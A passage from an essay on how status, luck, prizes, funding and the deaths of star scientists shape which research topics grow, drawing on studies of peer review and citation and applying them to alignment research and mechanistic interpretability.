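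Scientists also read arguments, which should make them less dependent on the crowd than people choosing songs. This partly supports the sceptic, because a good argument can persuade readers whoever wrote it, and Merton's cases of independent discovery suggest that someone else would often have made it before long. But readers must first notice the argument, and a well-known name helps with that. The quality of a topic is also much harder to judge than that of a song, which people can hear in a few minutes, so quality may restrict which alignment topics succeed less than it restricted which songs did.

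Funders are the hardest case for the sceptic. A funder can make a topic worth trying for hundreds of researchers at once, which is closer to creating the conditions for a wave than to triggering one. One of Wentworth's readers thought the incentives around Open Philanthropy and Anthropic mattered about as much as the recruitment Wentworth blamed. A sceptic could reply that funders respond to the same models and incidents as everyone else, and would have paid for the topic whoever was in charge. That is plausible when the evidence is clear, but much less so when it is unclear and one or two funders pay for most of the work, because a single person's judgement can then decide whether a topic gets any money.

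## Does high status show better judgement or earlier luck?

When one person's judgement can decide whether a topic gets any money, it matters how people reach such positions. Colleagues might admire a chemist for running excellent experiments, spotting flaws in other people's papers, or sensing which problems are worth ten years of work. Someone with one of these abilities may lack the others. A student who follows a leader into a new topic is relying on the leader's ability to pick topics. But scientists earn much of their status by doing good work, and most research on status examines how people judge finished work.

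### How a name changes the reception of the same work

Merton had to rely on papers that were nearly equal, whereas *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) used a single paper. Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, both members of the research team, had written it together. Smith was a Nobel laureate in economics with about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar, and Inoua was an early-career researcher at the same institute with 42. The editor of a finance journal invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and the team randomly varied whether each saw Smith's name, Inoua's name or neither.

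Of those who replied to an invitation that named no author, 31 per cent agreed to review the paper. Smith's name raised this to 39 per cent, while Inoua's made no clear difference. The main test used 313 reviewers who had agreed to review the paper before seeing an author's name. Of these, 23 per cent recommended rejection when the manuscript carried Smith's name, compared with 48 per cent when it carried no name and 65 per cent when it carried Inoua's. About a fifth of those who saw Smith's name would have accepted the paper as it stood, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

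Journals usually ask more than one reviewer, which can widen the gap. If two reviewers judged independently at these rates, and the editor turned down any paper that either wanted to reject, Smith's version would get through 60 per cent of the time, the anonymous version 27 per cent and Inoua's 12 per cent.

The reviewers had nothing to gain from flattering a laureate, because the authors would never learn the reviewers' identities. They also rated Smith's version higher on specific points, such as whether the data supported the conclusions. Huber and colleagues think many reviewers knew Smith's earlier work and assumed this paper must be good. But they tested only one paper, and few pairs of co-authors are so unequal. Reviewers were also gentler if they had learned from the invitation that Inoua was the author and agreed anyway. Inoua's overall disadvantage compared with anonymous review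 was then no longer statistically significant, but Smith's advantage was significant.

Evidence from computer science, which is closer to alignment, points the same way but is weaker. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* covered 21,535 articles from 71 leading conferences. Newcomers had a smaller share of the articles at conferences where reviewers could see authors' names, even after allowing for each conference's size, age and reputation. But conferences choose their own review methods, so those that hide names may also welcome newcomers in other ways.

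Authors' names can matter even when readers could easily look them up. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a voluntary body that sets technical standards for the internet, announces each new proposal by email. Between 2000 and 2003, its clerical staff sometimes replaced some authors' names with "et al.", mostly when they were busy just before a meeting. Simcoe and Waguespack (2009), in *What's in a (Missing) Name?*, used these omissions to study 3,719 proposals submitted on people's own initiative. They counted authors as high-status if they had ever chaired an IETF working group, a role similar to editing a journal.

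When the announcement listed every author and none was a chair, the IETF published 5.5 per cent of the proposals. The rate was 10 percentage points higher when a chair was among the named authors. It was 5 points lower when the announcement used "et al.", even if no author was a chair, probably because proposals that arrived in a rush did worse anyway. When the "et al." hid a chair's name, the rate fell by a further 6.6 points. So about two-thirds of the chairs' advantage came from having their names in the email, although anyone who opened the proposal would have found them on the front page.

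That estimate is rough, since only 127 of the proposals had a hidden chair. It is also unclear what readers inferred from the names. Simcoe and Waguespack ran another analysis that accounted for how many documents the hidden authors had already published with the IETF. Hiding an author with a long publication record still hurt a proposal, but hiding a chair no longer did. Readers may therefore have cared more about what the authors had done than about the office they held.

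Names made no difference to another 1,326 proposals, most of which working groups had more or less commissioned. The IETF published 47 per cent of these, and people had reason to read them whoever wrote them. Other proposals had to compete for readers, at a time when about 80 new or revised documents arrived each week, averaging 23 pages. Those on which a chair's name was hidden were mentioned on fewer email lists. A well-known name seems to have helped mainly by getting a proposal discussed, as Merton would have expected.

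If readers rely so much on names, a scientist's older papers should gain citations when the scientist suddenly gains status. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) tested this with scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a major honour for US life scientists. The appointment brings a large research budget, so they looked only at papers published before it, which the money could not have improved. They paired each paper with one by a scientist who had won an early-career prize but not this appointment. Each pair came from the same journal and year and had almost identical citation histories up to the appointment.

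Across all 3,636 pairs, the new investigators' papers gained a few citations at first, but the gain faded. Papers that were at least three years old gained nothing. Papers from the year just before the appointment gained about 24 extra citations over the next ten years, compared with an average total of 68 for the paired papers. That is enough to move a paper from the 72nd percentile to the 81st.

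Status looks more powerful in a less careful comparison. When Azoulay and colleagues matched similar scientists instead of similar papers, the papers that investigators wrote after their appointment got about 12 per cent more citations. Comparing only papers from the same journal removed more than a third of that gap. Better work probably explains some of the gap, and the investigators' larger budgets may have made that work possible.

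The small effect in biology is compatible with the large one in finance. Reviewers of the finance paper saw the name of either a laureate or a near-unknown, and otherwise had only the manuscript to judge by. The new investigators in biology were already distinguished, and readers could see which journal had accepted each paper and how often it had been cited. Among papers from the year before appointment, the gain was larger for those in less prestigious journals and on newer subjects. It was also larger for younger scientists and less-cited ones.

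In all these cases, researchers' names mattered most when readers had little else to judge by. A new research agenda in alignment has few results and no agreed test of success, so its author's name could easily count for more than a biologist's does. This is an extrapolation, because the studies all concern how people receive finished papers and proposals.

### Whether readers are right to use names

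An author's name can sway readers and still make their judgement more accurate. Simcoe and Waguespack looked for evidence of this in how documents fared after publication. If the IETF had been publishing weak proposals because a chair had written them, the chairs' published documents should have been worse than other people's and received fewer citations.

The chairs' documents mostly did not receive fewer citations than other people's. Other IETF documents cited the chairs' work more, though this could be deference. Patents cited both groups about equally, and patent applicants had less reason to flatter the chairs. The results for academic journals were unclear, with one analysis showing fewer citations for chairs. Simcoe and Waguespack tentatively concluded that the names carried information about quality. But a few outstanding documents by chairs could raise their average and hide some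 favouritism towards their weaker ones.

Even if a name is informative, a group can give it too much weight. Suppose an editor knows that 70 per cent of a laureate's papers are sound, and sends one of the papers to two reviewers. Each reads it independently and finds evidence that, on its own, would put the odds at 7 to 3 that the paper is unsound. The name and the two readings together leave a 30 per cent chance that it is sound.

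If each reviewer also takes the laureate's name into account before reporting, the name offsets their unfavourable reading, and both report that the paper could go either way. The editor, who also knows the name, combines it with two neutral reports and concludes that the paper is 70 per cent likely to be sound. Each person has reasoned sensibly, but together they have counted the name three times. Hiding the name from the reviewers would solve the problem, even if the editor still used it. The same repeated counting can hide researchers' private doubts about a famous team's agenda.

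### How much an early win is worth

Luck can help a career most when two people are almost equal and only one can win. In the Netherlands, the main programme for young scientists ranks applicants for an early-career grant and funds everyone above a strict cut-off. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the two applicants just above the cut-off in each competition with the two just below it. Their scores were so close that chance largely decided who won.

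Of the narrow winners, 26 per cent later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 per cent of the narrow losers. After eight years, the narrow winners had received about €180,000 more from major grants than the narrow losers, not counting the first grant of €250,000. The gap between the best and worst applicants was about €450,000, so the luck of landing just above the funding line was worth 40 per cent of that gap. Ten to sixteen years after the competition, 28 per cent of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19 per cent of the narrow losers. If the grant caused that difference, about a third of the narrow winners' professorships depended on winning it.

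Only 40 per cent of the losers applied for a mid-career grant, compared with 59 per cent of the winners, and this was not because they had left academia or moved abroad. Among those who applied, 44 per cent of the winners succeeded and 25 per cent of the losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners and kept their own success rate, about 15 per cent of them would have won a mid-career grant, instead of 10 per cent. Applying less often therefore explains about a third of the gap between the two groups in mid-career grants won.

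The rest could come from reviewers being impressed by the first grant, or from winners having more time to write good proposals. The winners do not seem to have become better scientists, since Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cut-off in later publications or citations.

Luck seems to matter less elsewhere. Traag, Brady and colleagues (2025), in *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, repeated the analysis for fourteen programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, 20 per cent of those who got early funding won later funding, compared with 18 per cent of those who didn't. Across all applicants, the figures were 26 and 15 per cent, so most of the overall gap probably reflected differences between the applicants. Early funding made researchers more likely to apply again but did not raise their later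 review scores.

Most of these funders had no strict cut-off, so the comparison is less clean than the Dutch one. Traag and colleagues also could not see whether unsuccessful applicants won money from another funder. The two studies suggest that one early win can have a lasting effect on a career, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the funding system.

Neither study shows that status is mostly luck. Chance decided between Dutch applicants ranked next to each other, but across the whole ranking, those whom reviewers placed higher had more publications and citations both before and after the competition. Both studies measured grants, publications and citations, so they don't directly show whether the winners became better judges of other people's work or of research topics.

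### Why a good record can mislead

A record of success is less convincing if many people could have succeeded by luck. Heesen (2016) illustrates this in *Academic superstars* with scientists who each have a year to repeat an experiment as often as they can. Those with the most repetitions get the most attention. In one version, the most competent scientists complete the most repetitions and become the stars. In another, everyone is equally competent but the equipment sometimes fails, so the stars are those whose equipment happened to work every time.

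Stars who succeeded through competence look the same from outside as those who succeeded through luck, but only the competent ones can be expected to keep doing better than other people.

A third version has both skill and luck. Suppose that each scientist attempts ten repetitions and becomes a star only if all ten succeed. An average scientist's attempts each succeed 80 per cent of the time, and a good scientist's succeed 90 per cent of the time. The chance of becoming a star is then 10.7 per cent for an average scientist and 34.9 per cent for a good one. If one scientist in twenty is good, the proportion of stars who are good is

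0.05 × 0.349 / (0.05 × 0.349 + 0.95 × 0.107) ≈ 0.15.

A star is therefore three times as likely as a randomly chosen scientist to be good, but 85 per cent of the stars are average scientists who got lucky. Heesen proved that the proportion of stars who are good can be arbitrarily small if good scientists are rare enough.

This can be a problem for a field that copies its stars. Suppose that good scientists are also better at choosing topics, and are right 85 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for average scientists. A typical star in the example would then be right about 72 per cent of the time. In the cascade model, everyone would follow this star, but copying a leader makes the field less accurate unless the leader is right at least 80 per cent or so of the time.

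Heesen argues that nobody can tell from past performance which superstars are competent and which are lucky. If so, a record of success is not the decisive reason Strevens assumed it to be for giving a scientist's next discovery more credibility. Heesen seems too pessimistic about long records. In the example, a second perfect year would raise the chance that a star is good from 15 to 36 per cent, and a third to 64 per cent.

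However, those figures are right only if each year is an independent test, and cumulative advantage can make a real star's later successes easier. Later grants are a particularly poor test because the Dutch winners gained so much from a narrow win. Citations to later papers may be a better test, because Azoulay and colleagues found that status alone added few citations for scientists who were already established. But a star's papers could still be better because of a larger budget rather than better judgement.

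Large differences in fame can also come from small differences in the work. In Heesen's main model, researchers ignore authors' names and read the most informative papers first. Suppose papers report two kinds of experiment and differ in how many repetitions of each they include. In a large field with papers for every combination of these numbers, one more repetition of both experiments at least doubles a paper's average number of readers. A paper with five repetitions of each would therefore average at least 16 times as many readers as a paper with one of each. Someone who judged the authors by their readership would greatly overestimate the difference between them.

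Stars may be useful to a field even if they were only lucky. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole argued that a field makes progress only if its members broadly agree on which ideas are acceptable, and that they agree because they accept the authority of its stars. This would work as long as people believed the stars deserved their authority. Heesen doubts that small communities need stars, since researchers in a community of up to a hundred or so can learn from experience whom to trust. Mechanistic interpretability was that small a few years ago, but a newcomer can no longer know everyone who works on it.

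### Whether eminent researchers forecast results better

Choosing a topic means predicting what research will find, which is a different skill from doing research or refereeing it. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) tested whether eminent academics are better at such predictions. They ran an experiment in which people did a task under 15 conditions, some offering money and others relying on other kinds of motivation. They asked 208 academic experts to forecast the results, along with doctoral students, undergraduates, business students and people recruited online.

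Among the experts, citations, academic rank, field, and experience with the kind of experiment in question were not associated with more accurate forecasts. A newcomer would normally look at these things when deciding whose opinion to trust.

The experts did have useful knowledge as a group, since their average forecast was close to the actual results and better than 96 per cent of the individual forecasts. Only about eight of the 208 experts would have beaten it, and nobody could have picked them out by status. A student who wanted to know how an experiment would turn out should have asked many academics, including junior ones, and averaged their answers, which works only if they answer separately.

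The experts also beat the non-experts overall, but not at ranking the 15 conditions by effectiveness. That exception matters for choosing topics, because a student with three possible projects only needs to know which would achieve the most, not exactly how much each would achieve.

Other signs predicted accuracy better than status did. Effort, confidence and success on other forecasts each helped somewhat to predict who would do well, especially among the non-experts. DellaVigna and Pope used these signs to pick a group of non-experts, who then outperformed the experts on forecasts that had not been used to choose them. The forecasters had not expected these findings about who was accurate.

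The study is some of the best evidence against deferring to status, but it has limits. All of the experts were academics, and status might have correlated with accuracy in a sample with a wider range of ability. The experiment was also short and simple. Forecasting whether people will work harder for a bonus may draw on everyday knowledge of human behaviour, which junior academics have as much of as senior academics do. Long experience could be more useful for predicting whether a technical method will still work on much larger AI systems. The forecasters were also predicting the results of an experiment that somebody else had chosen, so the study did not test who is better at choosing what to research.

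### Picking promising topics

None of these studies tracked researchers' choices of topic to see whose turned out best. The reviewers and readers judged finished work, the grant studies measured careers, and the forecasters predicted the results of one experiment. So any case for trusting eminent researchers' choices of topic must rest largely on their other achievements.

High status is some evidence of good judgement, because someone with thirty years of important results must have worked on topics where important results were possible. But they may have inherited a good topic from a supervisor and stayed with it. A researcher who took up three unrelated topics before they became popular, and did well in each, has shown stronger evidence of choosing topics well than one who published just as much on a single topic.

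Even that evidence is hard to interpret if the researcher has followers. Suppose two topics are equally promising, and each person working on either has a 10 per cent chance of making a breakthrough. A leader picks one topic and attracts 50 people to it, while five people work on the other. The leader's topic is almost certain to produce at least one breakthrough, while the other has only a 41 per cent chance. The leader will seem to have chosen well, even though neither topic was a better choice.

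Counting breakthroughs per person would be fairer, since both topics have one for every ten people. An even better test would be to ask senior and junior researchers to rank a list of topics privately, then check the rankings several years later. The comparison should leave out topics that the senior researchers had publicly supported or funded in the meantime, because their support could have made their predictions come true.

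Such a test would need many predictions. A researcher who changes topic every six years makes only five choices in thirty years. Someone who chooses correctly 80 per cent of the time has a 74 per cent chance of getting at least four of the five right, compared with 53 per cent for someone who chooses correctly 70 per cent of the time. If a newcomer initially thinks a leader is equally likely to be either, learning that the leader got at least four of the five right should raise the probability that the leader is the 80 per cent chooser from 50 to only 58 per cent.

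## Do eminent scientists change what others study?

A researcher's influence on what others study may not match the quality of their judgement. Eminent scientists often work on topics that would have attracted others anyway, so counting their followers isn't enough to show their influence. Better evidence comes from cases where a leader disappears or gains status for reasons unrelated to how promising the topic is.

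### When a star scientist dies

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. They were among 12,935 scientists, roughly 5 per cent of the profession, who stood out for their funding, citations, patents or honours. The 452 died at an average age of 61, and about four in ten died suddenly.

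Azoulay and colleagues wanted to define subfields without relying on who cited or worked with whom. They took each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of their life, and used PubMed, a medical database, to find papers with similar keywords, titles and abstracts. Each set of related papers counted as one subfield. For example, the biologist Ira Herskowitz published 12 such papers before he died in 2003, so he had 12 subfields, one of which contained 72 related papers. The 452 stars had 3,076 subfields in total.

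For comparison, the team built 31,142 subfields in the same way around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. Each of these papers had appeared in the same journal and year as a paper by a star who had died, with a similar number of authors and citations, and the two stars' ages differed by no more than five years. The two groups of subfields had developed similarly until the deaths.

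After a star died, papers by the star's past co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Neither figure includes the star's own papers. Co-authors had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so total output still rose by about 5 per cent, though this increase could be due to chance. Grants followed the same pattern, and the fall and the rise both grew over the following years.

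The 8.6 per cent rise means that papers by people who had never worked with the star declined less than they otherwise would have. On average, both groups of subfields began to shrink about two years before the star's death, or the equivalent date for a living star. An expected fall from 100 papers a year to 80, for example, would become a fall to about 87.

Most of the extra papers came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's established rivals. These newcomers, who were not necessarily new to research, worked on the subfield's central questions but used ideas from elsewhere. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by 14 per cent, while the number that cited it did not rise. The number of newcomers' papers that later ranked among the most cited 1 per cent for their year rose by 38 per cent, and the number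 of little-cited ones hardly changed.

Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. After the stars died, papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 per cent in the subfields of the more highly cited half, compared with 4 per cent for the other half. The stars do not seem to have kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on grant review panels for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and another three edited journals.

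Some barriers to outsiders remained after a star died. In the subfields of the more highly cited stars, the number of papers by non-collaborators rose by 22 per cent where the existing papers were relatively varied, and by 7 per cent where they were more alike. It also rose by 14 per cent where few of the star's collaborators had served on grant panels, but showed no clear rise where more of them had. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the main result, because the subfields may differ in other ways and some of the gaps could be due to chance.

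### Why stars can both attract and deter

After a star's death, the number of papers on the star's topic changed in opposite directions for co-authors and for others, which suggests that a star draws some researchers into a topic and keeps others out. If stars only attracted people, both groups should have written less about the topic after the death. If stars only kept people away, both should have written more. The total number of papers changed little, so someone who counted only the total might have concluded that the star had made no difference.

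Co-authors may have published less after the star's death because they had lost a source of ideas, equipment or grants, even though they still wanted to work on the topic. Earlier studies also found such a decline, especially among co-authors who had worked on similar subjects to the star. If lost support explains the decline, the star had kept them on the topic more through practical help than by persuading them that it was important.

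The newcomers may have come because the star's death left them more problems to work on, even if they had never been afraid of the star. A very productive scientist takes on many of a subfield's most accessible problems, which become available to others when the scientist dies. Papers by non-collaborators rose by 13 per cent where the star had written a larger share of the subfield's papers, and by about 6.5 per cent where the share was smaller. The more dominant stars may have been more intimidating, or they may have left more work for others.

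The newcomers did not publish more papers overall, because their work in the dead star's subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. It is hard to say whether science benefited, since nobody knows what the other subfields lost. In the working-paper version, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2015) wrote that stars were unlikely to be a net loss to science, but that they tended to hold on to their position "a bit too long". However, the effect came mostly from stars who died relatively young, so late retirement does not fully explain it.

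### Prizes and lucky neighbours

A prize gives a scientist more status without removing anyone from the field. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, examined 405 prizes and 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines. They linked a prize to a topic if the winner had published at least ten papers on it. They then matched each topic linked to a prize with five others from the same discipline that had no prize but had grown at a similar rate in each of the previous ten years. They compared growth on six measures, including numbers of papers, citations, newcomers and eminent scientists.

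The prizewinning topics began to pull ahead of the matched topics in the year after the prize. Ten years later they were producing about 40 per cent more papers a year and attracting 37 per cent more newcomers. Almost half of the newcomers were publishing for the first time. The topics also gained 47 per cent more scientists from the most cited 5 per cent of their discipline.

A gap of 40 per cent after ten years amounts to about 3.4 per cent extra growth a year. That is a lot for an established topic, but far too little to explain a wave as fast as the one in mechanistic interpretability. The effect also varied considerably between topics, and only 60 per cent of the prizewinning topics outgrew their matched topics.

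Jin and colleagues did not claim that the prizes caused this growth. Their matching rules out the simplest alternative, that committees chose topics whose papers and citations were already growing faster. But a committee may know things that publication counts do not yet show. If a chemist makes a breakthrough the year before winning a prize, the breakthrough could attract both the committee and many new researchers. The growth was larger when the prize rewarded recent work, which fits this explanation and a real effect of the prize equally well.

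More grant money does not seem to explain why topics grow after a prize. Among 2,853 topics with NIH funding, the number of grants stayed roughly flat after the prize, although other funders may have behaved differently. In Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon finds study*, Uzzi suggested that a prize for recent research makes people expect a boom. If so, people might join a topic because they expect others to, even if the prize has not changed their opinion of the science.

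Jin and colleagues' data might help to separate these explanations, because most winners had worked on several topics and the data include about four for each award. A breakthrough should mainly help the topic the committee meant to honour. If the winner's other topics grew just as fast, the winner's new status would be a more likely cause. Comparing winners' topics with those of scientists who narrowly missed a prize would be better still, if the committee had kept its shortlist.

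Some papers get extra attention because a famous scientist happens to publish in the same journal issue. *Bread Upon the Waters* (2025) uses the fact that, until the early 2000s, academics mostly read journals as printed issues in a library. Issues with a prominent author's paper circulated more, so readers were more likely to see the other papers in them. Papers by company researchers got more citations when the other authors in the issue were more prominent. The prominent authors had not recommended these papers or even worked on the same topics, so the extra citations probably came from attention alone. But editors might also have put their best papers in the same issue.

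Attention alone, apart from an author's fame, has a small effect on each reader. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) found that researchers who saw an invitation to review a paper later cited its author more often than researchers who missed the invitation because of when it arrived. The difference was about two extra citations per hundred people. An eminent scientist's main advantage may therefore be having so many readers.

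### Ideas that travel with new professors

Topics can also spread because researchers change jobs. Feynman diagrams, a tool for particle physics calculations, spread through American universities partly because a small group of young researchers from one institution took jobs elsewhere. Morgan, Economou and colleagues (2018), in *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas*, looked for the same process in computer science, using data on the 205 departments in the United States and Canada that award doctorates.

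The researchers tracked when each department first published on five topics: deep learning, topic modelling, incremental computing, quantum computing and mechanism design. In 88 of the 241 cases, or 37 per cent, the department had hired someone who already worked on the topic. In the rest, existing staff took it up.

Some of those 88 hires could have been coincidences, because departments hire people all the time. To check, Morgan and colleagues shuffled the titles of all the papers among their authors and counted how many adoptions would still seem to come from hiring. For mechanism design, hiring appeared to explain 48 per cent of adoptions in the real data and 21 per cent in the shuffled data. Three other topics showed smaller but clear differences. Deep learning showed no sign that hiring had mattered, with 35 per cent in the real data and 34 per cent in the shuffled data. They suggest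 that deep learning may have been such a good or popular idea that departments took it up without needing to hire anyone.

In 81 per cent of the adoptions through hiring, the topic moved from a more prestigious department to a less prestigious one. Only about 12 per cent of computer science professors work at a more prestigious university than the one that trained them, so almost any topic they bring with them will move in that direction. The 81 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that researchers in less prestigious departments were copying ideas from more prestigious ones.

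Prestige can still give weak ideas an advantage. Morgan and colleagues simulated how ideas spread between departments linked by hiring. They defined an idea's quality as the probability that it would pass along any one link. Good ideas spread widely from almost any department, but weaker ones spread much further when they started at a prestigious one. This is because prestigious departments train so many of the professors; 18 of the 205 departments had trained half of them.

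The simulations give a rough exchange rate between prestige and quality. If *d* is 0.1 for the most prestigious tenth of departments, 0.2 for the next tenth and so on, an idea of quality *p* spreads about as far as any other idea with the same value of

−*p* / log(1 − *d*).

An idea from the top tenth with a 10 per cent chance of passing along each link therefore spreads about as far as one from the fifth tenth with a 66 per cent chance. An idea from the seventh tenth or below could not spread that far even if it passed along every link.

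In this model, departments judge an idea by its quality alone, so prestigious departments have an advantage only because of where their graduates work. Real departments might also think better of an idea because it came from a famous university, as reviewers did when they saw a laureate's name on a paper, and that would increase the advantage. But the model makes hiring the main way ideas spread, and most of the real adoptions did not involve a relevant hire. "Quality" in the model means only how easily an idea catches on, so a shallow but fashionable idea might count as high quality.

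### Influence or similarity among co-authors

People who write papers together often end up studying the same topics. One may influence the other, or people with similar interests may tend to work together. For instance, two physicists who both enjoy computational problems might write a paper about magnets and later each take up quantum computing. Whoever switched first would appear to have influenced the other.

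*Collaboration and topic switches in science* (Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues, 2023) examined 20 topics in physics, computer science, and biology and medicine. For each topic, it tracked researchers who had never published on it but had recently worked on something else with a person who had. In all 20 topics, researchers whose co-authors were among the most productive 10 per cent of the topic's researchers were more likely to take it up in the following years than those whose co-authors were among the least productive 10 per cent. Ranking the co-authors by citations instead gave similar results, with a few exceptions.

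Because the earlier papers were about something else, the newcomers were not simply continuing a joint project. Two other findings also suggest influence. The more co-authors a prominent researcher usually had on each paper, the less likely each was to follow, as one would expect if influence depends on time spent together. Prominent researchers' co-authors were also more likely to publish their first paper on the topic jointly with them. But this may mean that a senior colleague offered them a place on a project rather than persuaded them that the topic was promising.

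Venturini and colleagues acknowledged that they could not rule out similarity as an explanation. Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Impactful scientists have higher tendency to involve collaborators in new topics*, found direct signs of it among 3,420 physicists who had each published at least 50 papers. Physicists with many citations per paper were more likely to work with their regular collaborators on several topics, but they and those collaborators had also cited more of the same papers before they first worked together. These physicists may therefore have chosen collaborators who would have liked their next topic anyway.

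Zeng and colleagues also found that most collaborators did not follow a physicist to a new topic. An existing collaborator joined the physicist's work on the next new topic only about 11 per cent of the time, or 25 per cent if the two had published together in the past two years. This suggests that a leader's choice of topic usually doesn't determine what even close colleagues study. But some collaborators may have read the leader's papers on the new topic and taken it up separately, which this study would have missed.

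Researchers can also follow superstars they have never met. In *Don't follow the leader* (2023), later published as *The innovation trade-off* (2025), Kelty, Baten and colleagues measured how often physicists cited superstars. Physicists with strong connections to superstars published more and were cited more than those with none, but their work was less innovative and more repetitive. The superstars themselves introduced about ten times as many new combinations of terms as other physicists. Following superstars may make people less original, but it may also be that less original people choose to follow them, or that anyone who joins a crowded topic finds fewer new things to say.

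### Evidence from machine learning

Recent studies of machine learning are more about the prominence of companies than the status of individual researchers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that papers with funding from large technology companies got more citations, but were more insular and relied more on recent work. Readers may be deferring to the companies' names, but the papers may also be better because the companies could afford larger experiments.

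The history of language-model research is similarly ambiguous. According to *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025), companies such as Google and Microsoft published the most papers in the early years, but several universities had overtaken them by 2024. The universities may have followed the companies' lead, but openly available models had also made the research much easier.

Scientists who stay out of a wave may be at a disadvantage even if nobody leads it. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) studied scientists during the rise of deep learning and found that those who kept their earlier topics got fewer citations. The declining popularity of those topics accounted for only about a fifth of the difference. The study does not show that staying caused the rest, since the people who stayed may have differed from those who moved. But a young researcher who saw this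 pattern would have had a reason to move, regardless of what any leader said.

AI research as a whole does not seem to be converging on a few leaders' favourite subjects. *Paper Espresso* (2026) found up to 408 new topics a month. The variety of topics stayed roughly constant, at a level equivalent to papers spread evenly over about 240 topics. The typical topic took eight months to peak, then lost half its prominence within a month. Leaders could still decide which topics become prominent, even if they don't reduce the number of topics.

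### How the results bear on the four views

The changes that followed stars' deaths are hard to explain as the end of an information cascade. A death adds no evidence about a topic, and everyone can still see the star's choices, so people who had rationally copied those choices would have no reason to leave, and people who had stayed away would have no new reason to join. The results fit better with the view that leaders steer research through money, jobs and coordination. Co-authors lost a partner who had made the topic easier to work on, and newcomers lost a competitor. But the total number of papers changed little, so the sceptic is partly right too, in that the size of these topics did not depend on their stars.

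A topic may grow after a prize because a committee of experts recognised its promise, in which case the people who followed the committee's choice were well informed. Or, as the sceptic would say, the topic may have been about to grow anyway. A cascade is a less likely explanation for ten years of growth, because it would have to survive the new results from those years. Deep learning also supports the sceptic's view, since it spread to new departments without any detectable help from hiring. Hiring did help the other four topics spread, which supports the view that jobs steer research.

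Kelty and colleagues' finding is the most favourable to the view that leaders start waves carrying little information, since that view would roughly predict a crowd producing repetitive work around a star. The co-author studies are evidence for practical influence, but similar interests could explain much of the pattern. In that case, the leader would again be getting credit for choices others would have made anyway.

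### From the life sciences to alignment

The best of these studies, on the deaths of star scientists, covers academic life scientists in small, specialised subfields that averaged about 76 papers each. That is closer to the size of a single alignment research agenda than to that of a whole discipline, which favours applying the result to alignment. Newcomers entered close-knit subfields less readily, although that difference was not statistically clear. This may be relevant to alignment because its researchers have complained that the field is insular.

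The age of a field probably matters more. The stars who died had worked in established subfields, where an outsider might reasonably think that the main positions were taken. A new alignment topic may have only a few researchers, and a leader who joins will probably attract many more people than they deter. Azoulay and colleagues noted that some control by leaders might even help a new field, because people who share assumptions and methods can build on one another's work more easily.

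The findings on star deaths are harder to apply to companies. The data did not systematically identify scientists who worked in industry, and Azoulay and colleagues left open whether the findings applied there. They expected insiders to be more likely to take over where research needs expensive equipment. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) describes a large gap between companies and universities in access to computing power. If a leading researcher at an AI company left, colleagues would still have the company's models and computers, which outsiders trying to enter the area would lack. The subfields that relied most on large clinical trials are a partial test, since those trials also need a lot of infrastructure. The effects there were similar in size to those elsewhere, but too uncertain to settle the question.

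AI research also moves faster. The effects of scientists' deaths and prizes built up over five to ten years, and few AI topics stay prominent for that long. A leader in AI might therefore have a large effect at the start of a topic and almost none a year later, a pattern that studies designed for biology would miss.

Alignment leaders also rarely leave a topic for reasons unrelated to its promise, as happens when a scientist dies suddenly. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, chose to change direction and published its reasons. Researchers who moved after that may have been persuaded by those reasons rather than by the team's status.

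## Interpretability research and its leading teams

Mechanistic interpretability has one of the best public records of any alignment topic. Its leading teams, at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, helped popularize sparse autoencoders, and both later turned towards more practical work and published their reasons. The teams chose when to move, but the order of events and what people knew at each point can still be evidence for or against the four views. Each column here shows roughly what the record should look like if that view is right.

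| | Leaders start waves with little information | Followers are well informed | Leaders steer through money, jobs and coordination | Leaders get credit for others' waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves first? | A prominent team with thin evidence | A team with better evidence than its followers | Whoever offers the jobs, grants or tools | Several groups at about the same time, famous or not |
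| Did followers have contrary evidence? | Yes, and they set it aside | Some, but weaker than the leader's | Perhaps, but incentives outweighed it | No, they saw what the leader saw |
| Were the reasons public? | Few were, or few people could check them | Yes, or the leader had earned trust | It matters little | Yes, and others had given them already |
| Did money or tools move too? | Not necessarily | Not necessarily | Yes, before the followers did | Perhaps, for everyone at once |
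| Does an outside event explain the timing? | No | Only if the leader understood it better | Only if it changed the funding | Yes |

The most useful clues are what followers knew before the leaders moved, and whether people with no tie to the leaders were moving too.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Each layer of a language model represents every word or part of a word in a text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Most of these numbers don't individually stand for something readable, such as a topic or a grammatical role, though researchers once hoped they would. Networks seem to fit more concepts into a layer than the layer has numbers, so each number helps represent many concepts. Researchers call this superposition.

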